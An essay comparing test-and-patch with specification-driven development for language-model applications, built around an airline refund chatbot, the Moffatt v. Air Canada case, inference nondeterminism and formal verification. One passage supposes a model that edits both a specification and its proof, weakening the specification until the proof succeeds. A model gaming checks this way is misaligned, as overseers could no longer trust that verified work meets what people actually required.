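# Test-and-patch versus specification-driven development for software with nondeterministic components

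## What is being compared, and where the nondeterminism comes from

Software engineers have two broad ways of making a program reliable. They can write down what the program must do, then design it and check it against that specification, or they can run the program and fix the failures they find. Most teams do some of both. Choosing between them has become harder since companies began putting language models in their products. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can give different outputs for the same input, and engineers call any part of a program that can do this a *nondeterministic component*.

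A *specification* states which behaviours of a system or component are acceptable, precisely enough to check against. In *specification-driven development*, a team writes the specification first, keeps it current, and builds and checks the software against it. *Test-and-patch* means running the software and fixing each failure as it turns up. *Verification* checks whether software meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether the specification is what people needed. An airline's refund system that correctly applies a rule the airline didn't want would pass verification but fail validation.

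### One wrong refund, two repairs

Suppose an airline's website has an assistant that answers questions about refunds and issues them when a request qualifies. A language model reads the customer's message along with a *prompt*, the text that instructs the model. Here the prompt includes the refund policy. Software that uses a language model as a component is a *language-model application*. If it also uses tools to carry out a series of actions, such as looking up a booking and then issuing a payment, it is an *agent*.

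British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided a real dispute of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website in November 2022, after their grandmother died. According to a chatbot there, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline ruled this out. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the reduction and did not get it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

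Air Canada's chatbot was probably not a language model. A company spokesperson told National Magazine, in *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that the chatbot was developed before generative AI became available, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* raises the possibility that it was a scripted bot with an inaccurate or outdated script. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) nonetheless list the case among recent AI failures in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. If the bot did run from a script, the failure required no randomness, because the script contained a wrong sentence and nothing kept it consistent with the correct one elsewhere on the website.

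The language-model assistant could make the same mistake while able to issue refunds itself. For example, a customer writes after flying home from a funeral, and the assistant approves a bereavement refund that the policy excludes.

A test-and-patch team starts from the log of that conversation. A developer adds a sentence to the prompt telling the chatbot not to grant bereavement fares after travel is complete. The developer also saves the customer's message as a new case in the team's *evaluation*, a set of graded cases the team runs on the application to estimate how often it behaves as intended. If the new case passes and the old cases show no *regression* (behaviour that was right before the change and wrong after it), the team releases the new prompt. All this may take an afternoon. Air Canada responded in a similar way. In February 2023 its representative admitted that the chatbot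 had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the company had noted the issue so it could update the bot.

A specification-driven team starts by asking which requirement the refund broke. Perhaps the specification already prohibited refunds after travel, but nothing enforced the rule. The rule is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every valid run, and the team has to decide which part of the system should enforce it. For the payment, an obvious candidate is a *gate*, deterministic code that blocks the payment if the request is dated after the last flight, whatever the model has written. But the gate doesn't control what the assistant tells customers, and in Moffatt's case the assistant's words alone created the liability. To address that, the team might have the assistant and the policy page take their conditions from a single text.

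The requirement may also have been missing, and Moffatt's dates show how easily that happens. Moffatt flew to Toronto on November 12, applied for the reduced fare on November 17, and had a return flight booked for November 18 on a separate one-way ticket. The sentence from the policy page that the tribunal reports does not settle whether Moffatt's travel had "been completed" on the 17th, and the tribunal did not have to decide. A prompt that copies the policy has the same gap. This is *underspecification*, which means that the text leaves out a requirement that matters, so several conflicting behaviours fit it. The model may then choose different behaviours for different customers. Rewording the prompt fixes this only after somebody at the airline has decided whether such travel counts as completed.

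Both teams end up with a new test case, so the use of tests does not distinguish the two approaches. They differ in which requests the repair covers. The developer writes the patch for the message that failed and hopes it also works for similar ones. The specification-driven repair covers every request that falls under the rule, provided that the team has stated the rule correctly and can enforce it. It also takes more work per failure, so an airline that sees one such refund a year might reasonably decide against it.

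### Writing the code, or running in the product

A language model can write ordinary code, which stays the same until somebody changes it, or it can run inside the product and generate a new output each time. People often confuse these two uses when they argue about nondeterminism.

The developer Steven Sklar argues in *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (sklar.rocks, 2026) that when a model writes code, only the result has to be exact. In his view, programmers have always reached the same result in different ways and in different languages, and a model that writes the code differently on each attempt is just another example of this. He treats the model as an actor in the engineering process, with code as its output.

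*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the security firm Trail of Bits, disputes a popular comparison between models and compilers. A compiler is supposed to preserve a program's meaning when translating it, and its developers treat any failure to do so as a bug. A model offers no such guarantee. The essay describes a test in which three leading models of late 2025 translated a one-line C function, which adds 1 to an integer, into Python. All three gave the same answer, which changed the function's meaning because the result in C is undefined if the number grows too large for its storage, whereas Python integers simply get bigger. Since the models agreed, variation in their output cannot have caused the error.

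Code, however, stays fixed while someone inspects it. In another of the firm's examples, a user asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to repair a crash in a plagiarism detector. Claude rewrote a function that had been working, which stopped the crash but left the tool with no output. A reviewer ran the unit tests, which failed, and restored the original code. Claude had made the mistake confidently, but it reached nobody because the finished code could be tested before anyone relied on it.

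Developers have no such pause with the refund assistant's replies, because the model writes each one while the customer waits. They can study a sample of replies in advance, or put automatic checks between the model and the customer, but they cannot review the reply itself the way they review code. Sklar advises shifting work from the running job to the writing job by having a model write a tool, testing the tool, and having agents call it. A model could write the function that calculates a refund this way, and the function could be as deterministic as any other. Developers also have tools that generate larger programs from written specifications. The conversation with the customer still stays in the running job, which is where nondeterminism causes trouble.

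### Why the same request gets different answers

The most familiar cause of nondeterminism is deliberate random sampling. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the server converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. Low values of a setting called *temperature* favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the server always picks the one with the highest score.

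Setting the refund assistant's temperature to 0 would not make it fully deterministic, according to the documentation of Anthropic's programming library, which still recommends values near 0 for analytical tasks. Developers who build on some newer models cannot lower the temperature. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 or no value as the only settings that model accepts, and Anthropic tells developers to omit the setting on that model's successors too. Code that sets a temperature can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

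Why would a model at temperature 0 vary at all? The explanation starts with arithmetic. Computers store most fractional numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, the 0.1 is lost to rounding because the other number is so much larger. A model's scores are the result of enormous numbers of additions, and doing them in a different order can change a score very slightly. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, it can swap their order.

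*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes changes in the order in which numbers are added to *batching*. To save time, a server groups requests from different users and processes them together. Its *kernels* (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor, or GPU) split up long sums differently for groups of different sizes. Group size depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment, although nothing in their messages leaks into the answer. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which might finish in an unpredictable sequence. The paper rejects that explanation because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times returns identical bits every time.

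To measure the effect, they sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

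One changed token can change the rest of a text, because each later token depends on the earlier ones. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw this in *LLM-42* when they ran 350 requests alone and then again under a realistic load. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but almost no tokens matched after the first difference.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing kernels that add in the same order whatever the size of the group. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. Within two weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a deterministic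 mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for eleven simultaneous requests. When one of the eleven needed deterministic output, the whole group had to go through slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. They suggest that this slowdown may explain why engineers largely reserve deterministic modes for debugging and verification rather than using them in live services. They propose generating at full speed, recomputing short stretches in a fixed order, and rolling back only where the two results differ.

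The existing deterministic modes don't remove all the variation either. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines deterministic output and tests the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM against that definition, varying batch size and three other things that a server may change between runs. Most configurations matched bit for bit on one model, but on the other, every configuration produced mismatches in all four kinds of test. The team then built a serving engine from the definition and proved that it conforms, subject to stated assumptions. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons they ran. This is a small success for specification-driven development on a property that can be defined exactly. However, a mismatch in the underlying scores need not change the wording of the answer, and the paper does not call every mismatch a bug.

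The remaining source of variation acts over months, as companies replace the models that applications depend on. In the seven weeks to November 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and on September 30 it gave users two months' notice that it would retire Sonnet 4.5. Some of the differences between models appear without any change to the developer's code. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a lower default for how much effort the model spends on a request, and a change to the short notes it writes between tool calls. An application that showed customers those notes as progress updates now stops showing updates, with no error message. A fixed random seed makes the draws repeatable, but Cohere's *Predictable outputs* warns that updates to the model may invalidate it. OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on both the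 old and new models before they switch.

For the airline, replacing the model is arguably the most serious of these causes because it can shift the overall pattern of answers, while sampling and batching scatter answers around a pattern that an evaluation can estimate. Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested. They say that when the prompt, the model or a tool changes, the team must retest whatever the change affects, because the old evidence may no longer hold.

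### Repeatable is not the same as reliable

Suppose the airline pays for deterministic serving and freezes its model. Identical messages now get identical replies, but customers word the same request differently. One writes, "My grandmother died and I flew last week. Can I get the bereavement fare?" and the assistant correctly refuses every time. Another writes, "Just back from Nan's funeral, how do I claim the reduced rate?" and the assistant wrongly approves every time. Determinism guarantees the same output only for the same input, so it doesn't ensure that the assistant treats a rewording the same way. Qin and colleagues state explicitly that a system can meet their definition and still be wrong. If Air Canada's bot ran from a script, it was presumably repeatable and would have misled every grieving customer who asked.

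A developer who can reproduce a failure exactly can find its cause faster and confirm that a patch works on that input. A temperature setting does not show how consistent current models are across repeated runs and rewordings, so this has to be measured.

The converse also holds: a system can vary and be perfectly correct. A specification picks out a *set* of permitted behaviours, and often a large one. For an input $x$, let $P(x)$ be the outputs that the specification permits and $O(x)$ the outputs that the system can produce. The system meets its specification on $x$ when

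$$O(x) \subseteq P(x).$$

Determinism means only that $O(x)$ has a single member, which may lie inside $P(x)$ or outside it. The Feynman texts show that outputs can differ and still be correct. The runs diverged over how to describe his birthplace, but both continuations were true because Queens is part of New York City. The refund assistant may likewise express its condolences in many ways, but the amount it pays for a given claim must not vary, and its wording about the claims deadline must stay within narrow limits.

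The strict condition is hard for a language model to meet. Random sampling gives a great many texts, including bad ones, at least a small chance of appearing, so $O(x)$ will usually include outputs outside $P(x)$ unless something other than the model blocks them. An engineer can estimate the probability that an output falls inside $P(x)$, but that probability depends on which inputs arrive. A reliability claim must therefore also come with its *operating conditions*, meaning the range of inputs, users and surroundings for which it holds. Pan and colleagues ask for a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence, all of which are missing from a claim such as "The assistant is 99% accurate".

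There are four competing views on how to make such software reliable. Advocates of specification hold that reliability comes from stating the requirements and verifying the design against them before release. Advocates of testing and repair reply that people discover most of what matters by running the system, so good software comes from fixing the failures they observe. A third group would put the effort into designing the system around the model, because engineers in other fields have long built dependable systems from random parts and fallible people. Sceptics doubt that any of these methods will work for a component that accepts open-ended language and whose failures follow no known law.

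## The case for specifying and verifying before release

Advocates of specification start from the fact that a program is a text. Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), argued that people can in principle work out everything a program will do by reasoning from that text alone. Someone who has done so knows how the program behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. Hoare also supplied a notation for such reasoning:

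$$P\,\{Q\}\,R$$

This means that if the condition $P$ is true before the program $Q$ starts, then $R$ will be true when $Q$ finishes. Programmers call $P$ the *precondition* and $R$ the *postcondition*.

### Proving that a refund is right

The refund assistant needs a function, written as ordinary code, that works out how much to pay. Suppose a customer has $n$ tickets, paid $f_i$ for ticket $i$, and would have paid $b_i$ for it at the bereavement fare. The function should return the total difference, so its postcondition is

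$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (f_i - b_i),$$

and a sensible precondition is that $0 \le b_i \le f_i$ for every ticket.

Writing the precondition reveals a problem. A customer who bought a ticket in a sale may have paid less than the bereavement fare. The difference would then be negative, and the function would reduce the refund on the customer's other ticket by that amount. Under this precondition, the code that calls the function has to remove such tickets first. The airline might prefer to count them as zero, but either way somebody makes the decision before a customer is affected.

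The function itself is a loop. It starts with $r = 0$ and adds $f_i - b_i$ for one ticket at a time. To prove it correct for any number of tickets, the developer looks for an invariant of the loop, and here it is that after $k$ tickets

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (f_i - b_i).$$

The invariant holds at the start, when $k$ and $r$ are both 0. If it holds before a pass through the loop, it holds afterwards, because the pass adds the next term. When the loop ends, $k = n$, so the invariant gives the postcondition. With tickets at \$800 and \$830 and bereavement fares of \$480 and \$500, $r$ goes from 0 to 320 to 650. A test with these fares would check only this case, while the proof covers every itinerary and set of fares that meets the precondition.

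Hoare's own example was a program that divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction. The proof took twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious". It doesn't establish that the program finishes, so developers have to prove that separately. $P\{Q\}R$ describes only what holds if $Q$ finishes, so the theorem remains true even when $y$ is 0 and the program subtracts 0 forever.

### From one function to a system

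Nobody could reason about a large program line by line in this way, so the method depends on reuse. Hoare pointed out that once a developer has proved what a function does, the proof of any program that calls it can take that result as given. The developer can also swap the function for another that meets the same conditions. Programmers now call such a pair of conditions a *contract*. The contract for the airline's payment module might require an approved claim with a fixed amount and guarantee that the module pays that amount once. The people who write the rest of the system can then work from the contract without knowing the module's code.

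Contracts describe one call at a time, but many failures come from several programs running at once and exchanging messages that may arrive late or not at all. To find these failures, engineers use *model checking*. They describe the design as a set of states and permitted steps, and a tool searches the reachable states for one that breaks an invariant. If the invariant is that the airline never pays a claim twice, the tool might report a sequence in which the assistant requests a payment, the payment service pays, its confirmation gets lost, the assistant repeats the request, and the service pays again. Each program did what its developer intended. An ordinary test would find the fault only if it happened to lose the confirmation. The usual repair is to number the claims and have the service ignore a repeated number.

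The number of possible states makes model checking difficult. If a claim can be in any of five states, ten claims have about 9.8 million combinations and twenty have about 95 trillion. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021) lists this "state-space explosion" as a weakness of model checking and automation as a strength. Theorem proving, by contrast, can handle even infinitely many states but takes a great deal of labour.

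For the largest proofs, engineers use a *proof assistant* such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean. They write the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step is valid. Readers then have to trust the checker rather than whoever wrote the proof, but they still have to read the theorem to see whether it states what they wanted.

### How much a clean test run proves

Edsger Dijkstra said in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* that testing is good at showing the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He wanted programmers to ask first what a convincing proof would look like and then write a program to fit it. But the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he accepted testing every input as enough to show a function is correct when it has only finitely many inputs.

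Running every line of code is a much weaker test than trying every input. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* gives the example of a fragment that divides the smaller of two numbers by the larger. Two tests, using the pairs (4, 2) and (8, 16), together run every line and pass, but the fragment fails whenever the larger number is 0.

A short calculation shows how far testing can go when nobody can try everything. Suppose developers run $n$ test cases, drawn independently from the operating conditions, and each has the same probability $p$ of failing. The chance that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual convention, a failure rate remains plausible as long as it would produce a clean run more than 5% of the time. The borderline is

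$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small.

The airline therefore needs 2,995 representative test requests without a failure to show that the assistant wrongly approves fewer than 1 request in 1,000. If it stops at 1,000, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 still has a 37% chance of a perfect score. A perfect score on 200 cases leaves a failure rate of about 1.5% plausible, or 150 wrong decisions in every 10,000. Doctors use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that after $n$ operations without complications, the risk could still be as high as $3/n$.

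For aircraft, the required testing time is impractically long. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour, which excludes software faults, an exemption they consider unreasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, so the target is not excessive. By the $3/p$ rule, demonstrating it takes 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

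Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) uses a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

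They also asked whether developers could reach the target faster by repairing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini put the same limit in another form. An observer with no prior knowledge of a program, who has watched it run for a time $t_0$ without failure, should expect it to survive a further time $t$ with probability

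$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has, on that evidence alone, an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Anyone who claims much better odds needs another basis for confidence, and advocates of specification find it in knowledge of the design.

The argument is weaker for refunds than for flight controls. An airline may accept one error in 1,000, and it can run 3,000 test requests. It is harder to make those requests resemble what customers will write, and to collect fresh evidence whenever the prompt or the model changes. The failure of testing at $10^{-9}$ also doesn't show that proof succeeds there. Littlewood and Strigini warned that proofs can contain mistakes, and that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance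 for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem for which proofs did so.

### What verified systems cost, and what they caught

The strongest candidate since then is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. According to the *seL4* paper, the team proved that the C code, except for about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, always behaves as an abstract specification permits. The proof is 200,000 lines of Isabelle.

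Two features of that proof matter for nondeterministic components. First, the specification leaves choices open. For example, it lets the kernel run any ready program next, and the code then settles on one rule for choosing. This is the condition $O(x) \subseteq P(x)$ from the previous section, proved for a real system. Second, the team made no assumptions about the programs that run on the kernel. In the proof, those programs can do anything with the memory they can access, so the guarantee holds whether they are sound, buggy or malicious. An advocate can therefore reasonably cite this proof against the objection that specification needs predictable parts.

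The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Design, specification and coding took only about two and a half. The team estimated that a second, similar kernel would take 8 person-years including the proof, twice the effort of conventional development without one.

The researchers found 160 bugs in the C code. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, says that testing and student projects had caught 16 of these before the team began verifying the C code in earnest. Heiser (2009) counted about 150 more in the design and another 150 in the specification, so the specification had roughly as many errors as the code. The team found the specification errors because a proof fails when the specification requires something the design can't do.

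CompCert is a formally verified compiler, as seL4 is a formally verified kernel. Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) describes how it translates a large subset of C into machine-level code, with a proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. His *Verifying a compiler* (2011) puts the effort at 50,000 lines of Coq and 4 person-years. The seL4 proof assumed that an ordinary compiler was correct, and a verified compiler can remove that assumption.

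Johnson and Butler of NASA argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems designed with it in mind. The seL4 team kept its problem manageable by limiting the proof to a single processor, switching off interrupts during most kernel operations, and banning several features of C.

Other organisations get much of the benefit without proving any code. Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the heaviest industrial users of specification, checks designs in TLA+, a language for describing a system's states and steps. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that model checking found a bug in the DynamoDB database that appeared only after a sequence of 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. Engineers needed two or three weeks to learn TLA+ well enough to get useful results. They did not prove that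 the final code matched the design. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes a broader mix of methods, including randomised testing, deliberately injected faults and, after release, checks of logs from running systems against the specification.

The group that wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software relied on detailed specifications, inspection and testing. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) reported that the last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each. One 6,366-line change to the navigation software had a 2,500-page specification. The group also measured its results statistically, and *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997) describes using reliability predictions and risk criteria to decide when to stop testing.

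In Cleanroom, a method Harlan Mills developed at IBM, programmers argue from the specification that their code is right, without running it. A separate team then tests it on inputs sampled from expected use. In 1987, Selby, Basili and Baker compared fifteen three-person teams building the same system. The ten Cleanroom teams met the requirements more fully than the other five and passed more of the tests. This is decent evidence that discipline helps on small projects, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the specification from that of the extra care.

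### Bugs outside the proof

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. It reported more than 325 bugs in widely used compilers. The tests also found some wrong translations in CompCert, a partly verified compiler, but these came from parts that the proof didn't cover. About six years of processor time found none in the verified part. This is strong evidence for verification, because the testers were looking for errors and the proof held where it applied.

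The evidence from distributed systems is more mixed. Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs. None was in the main protocols the proofs covered. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the interfaces between verified code and the operating system, network or file system. Such bugs can still cause customers to lose data.

The seL4 team openly states that its proof assumes the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code are correct, and writes that an attacker should look there. The team says the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation". Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody collects data on how often proved properties turn out to be false in practice.

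### The objection from cost, and the arrival of AI

Dijkstra expected that before the end of the 1970s programmers would be writing almost bug-free systems with a few per cent of the labour. Hoare predicted that the rising cost of errors would eventually make proof worthwhile, though he later reassessed his position. Fifty years on, most software still ships without a proof. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Specifications* that formal specifications are hard to write, so companies reserve them for cases such as chip design and nuclear reactor control, rather than programs like text editors, which users can restart after a crash.

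The refund function falls somewhere in between. If a person-year costs \$200,000, it would pay for about 300 mistaken refunds of the size in Moffatt's case. Proving the short loop above takes far less than a person-year, but proving the surrounding system might take several. Changes require further proof work. In seL4, adding a simple system call took a day to build and less than a week to reprove. Another change touched under 5% of the code but broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on, and repairing the proof took a person-year. An airline that revises its fare rules every season would have reason to worry about the second kind of change.

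Advocates can now reply, with good reason, that language models can do the proving. Models already write very large machine-checked proofs, and proof assistants suit them unusually well. A model proposes a step, and the proof assistant either accepts it and returns what remains to be proved, or rejects it so that the model tries something else. The model's confident mistakes waste computing time but do not get into the finished proof.

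In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for code together with a proof that the code met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for writing verified programs. Most tasks were the size of a single function. The results come from 2025 models, so they reveal little about the limits of today's models.

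*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay from 2026, is more cautious about whole systems. It describes the Lean-based verification projects it lists as mostly tens of thousands of lines long and largely manual, with models helping under careful guidance. That limitation may not last long, but the essay's other objection doesn't depend on how good models are at proving. Somebody must write a complete specification before anyone can prove a system correct, and for a messy business application the specification is often longer and harder to write than the program.

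The essay's own example shows how easily a specification goes wrong. To illustrate testing against general properties, it gives a check that, for any list, a sorting function returns a result in which each item is no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because the check doesn't require the result to contain the same items as the input. A person would never write that function by accident, but an automatic search for code that satisfies the check might well produce it, and a machine-checked proof would confirm that the function satisfies the check.

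When a model can produce proofs with little human effort, most of the remaining work is in the specification, and people may lose one way of finding errors in it. The seL4 team found many faults in its specification while struggling with the proof. Even if a model writes the proof, someone still has to decide whether a failed proof means the code or the specification should change. A model allowed to edit both could weaken the specification until the proof succeeds.

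A model could also be asked to write the specification. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed gave the same design task, involving search-and-rescue drones, to people and to systems of AI agents. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, summarises the preliminary results he presented at a seminar in September 2025. The agents produced documents in the correct form, but they fixed details too early and lost track of context, and he called the results "specifictions". Better models may well write better specifications, but the existing text doesn't contain the airline's decision about a ticket bought in a sale, so somebody with the authority to make that decision must make it.

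### Specifications for a component that writes sentences

Today's advocates agree that writing specifications is now the main problem, but they draw different conclusions from this. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, calls specification the "Achilles' heel" of formal verification. It proposes to "verify first" and "generate later", so that engineers check a design while it is still abstract, where the costliest mistakes occur, and then generate the code from it. They would still test by simulation late in development to complement the proofs. The article estimates that 100 to 120 person-years would produce eight to ten specifications for software that almost everyone uses, such as operating systems, databases and cryptographic libraries.

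That sum is small because so many users would share it. A kernel and a compiler were good first targets for the same reason, since both do a stable job for thousands of other programs. A refund policy belongs to one airline, which would pay the whole cost of specifying it and pay again whenever the policy changed.

Stoica and colleagues distinguish two kinds of specification for language-model applications. A *statement specification* describes what a task should accomplish, and a *solution specification* describes how to check whether an answer accomplishes it. Solving the equation $x^3 - x = 0$ has both, because anyone can check a proposed answer by substituting it into the equation. "What is the longest river in the world?" is a clear task, but the question gives the asker no way to check the answer. A request for a poem in Shakespeare's style has neither kind of specification.

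They believe the lack of such specifications keeps developers from building reliable systems out of models. Without knowing what each part should do, a team can't combine parts, replace one, or trace a failure to its source. They compare the usual way of repairing a prompt to debugging a huge program by looking at its output, changing a few lines and "hoping for the best". For the Air Canada case, they propose specifying the policies against which the system checks its answers, and having the chatbot ask customers to clarify ambiguous questions.

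This works well for the refund payment. "Apply the bereavement policy" is the statement specification. The solution specification is a short list that a gate can check: the request came before the customer travelled, the airline has not already paid the claim, and the amount equals the total difference in fares. Developers could prove the gate correct for every request, treating the model as the seL4 team treated the programs above its kernel.

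The assistant's sentences are harder to verify. The airline can require that no reply misdescribe the policy, but ordinary code can't reliably tell whether a reply does. A requirement can also be statistical. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a queue. A standard mathematical model specifies its random arrivals precisely, and engineers use statistics to check a real queue against the model. The airline could require that fewer than 1 reply in 1,000 misdescribe the policy. To verify that, it would need about 3,000 representative conversations without an error, and a person or system able to grade each one correctly.

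## The case for testing, observing and repairing

The large systems of the 1980s and 1990s were more reliable than many researchers had expected, even though hardly any of the software in use had been proved correct. This suggests that specification and proof are not the only way to make programs reliable. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) conceded that the problem had turned out to be "far less serious than predicted". Telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and took thousands of updates a year. He cited an analysis by Mackenzie of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, of which software errors explained only ten or so. Most of those came from a couple of cases of wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

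### What Hoare credited instead

Hoare gave much of the credit to management. Experienced engineers reviewed the work at each stage, and a designer who couldn't persuade them had to redo the design before the project moved on. Hoare thought testing was most valuable for what it revealed about a team's methods. A car maker that finds a faulty part looks for the cause in the production line, and a good software team likewise asks what led it to write the bug.

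Fixing each bug and carrying on also worked, which puzzled him, because nobody controls mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite. He explained that a few bugs cause failures right away, while a great many hardly ever do. People use even general-purpose programs in much the same ways, so the bugs on well-used paths show up early, and failures become rare once programmers have removed them.

Hoare illustrated this with a rough calculation. Suppose customers find 100 new errors a year in a mature system, and each is so obscure that it would recur about once in 5,000 years. The system must then contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 errors. Fixing every reported error for a thousand years would remove 100,000 of them and cut the error rate by only a fifth. Such a system is reliable under its usual operating conditions despite its many errors, and Hoare concluded that beyond a certain point both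 supplier and customer do better to leave errors this obscure alone.

Programmers also built in more protection than they strictly needed. In telephone exchanges, checking programs scanned the system's tables for implausible entries and reset them to safe values. Such checks lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. Losing a little data this way is acceptable in a telephone exchange, but Hoare would not have recommended the technique for air traffic control.

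Hoare's account doesn't support test-and-patch alone. He called the step from requirements to specification "the most crucial stage in the whole project", and he credited early research on proof with ideas that programmers now take for granted, such as type checking. The specifications he had in mind were mostly informal documents that people reviewed and argued over. His history is therefore much stronger evidence against proof as the source of ordinary software's reliability than against writing requirements down. Hoare based his survey on the experience of programmers and managers at firms such as IBM, but he didn't measure how much each practice contributed, and he presented the two kinds of bug as a conjecture. About twenty years later, John D. Cook found the paper still mostly contemporary. Systems had grown far larger, but formal methods were still uncommon.

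### Specifications that would not hold still

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) had argued much earlier that proof would never play this role, and called program verification "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining it to each other, simplifying the proof and using the result elsewhere. They described two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group gave way only after a third group reached the American result by another route. They thought the proof of a program was so long and dull that nobody would read it, so no community could correct it this way.

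That argument is weak today because a proof assistant can check every step without a human reader, and the proofs of seL4 and CompCert cover working systems of a kind that De Millo and colleagues thought impossible to verify. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepted that proving and programming are social activities but denied that formal verification conflicts with this. Lipton (2019) himself reported a colleague's complaint and took the title of his post, *A Polemical Overreach?*, from it.

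Their objection about specifications has held up better. What people want from a program begins as an informal idea, and translating it into a formal statement is itself an informal step. The statement also tends to be long and peculiar, and it changes, in their words, "daily or hourly". Computing the payroll of the French national railway, for example, took more than 3,000 pay rates.

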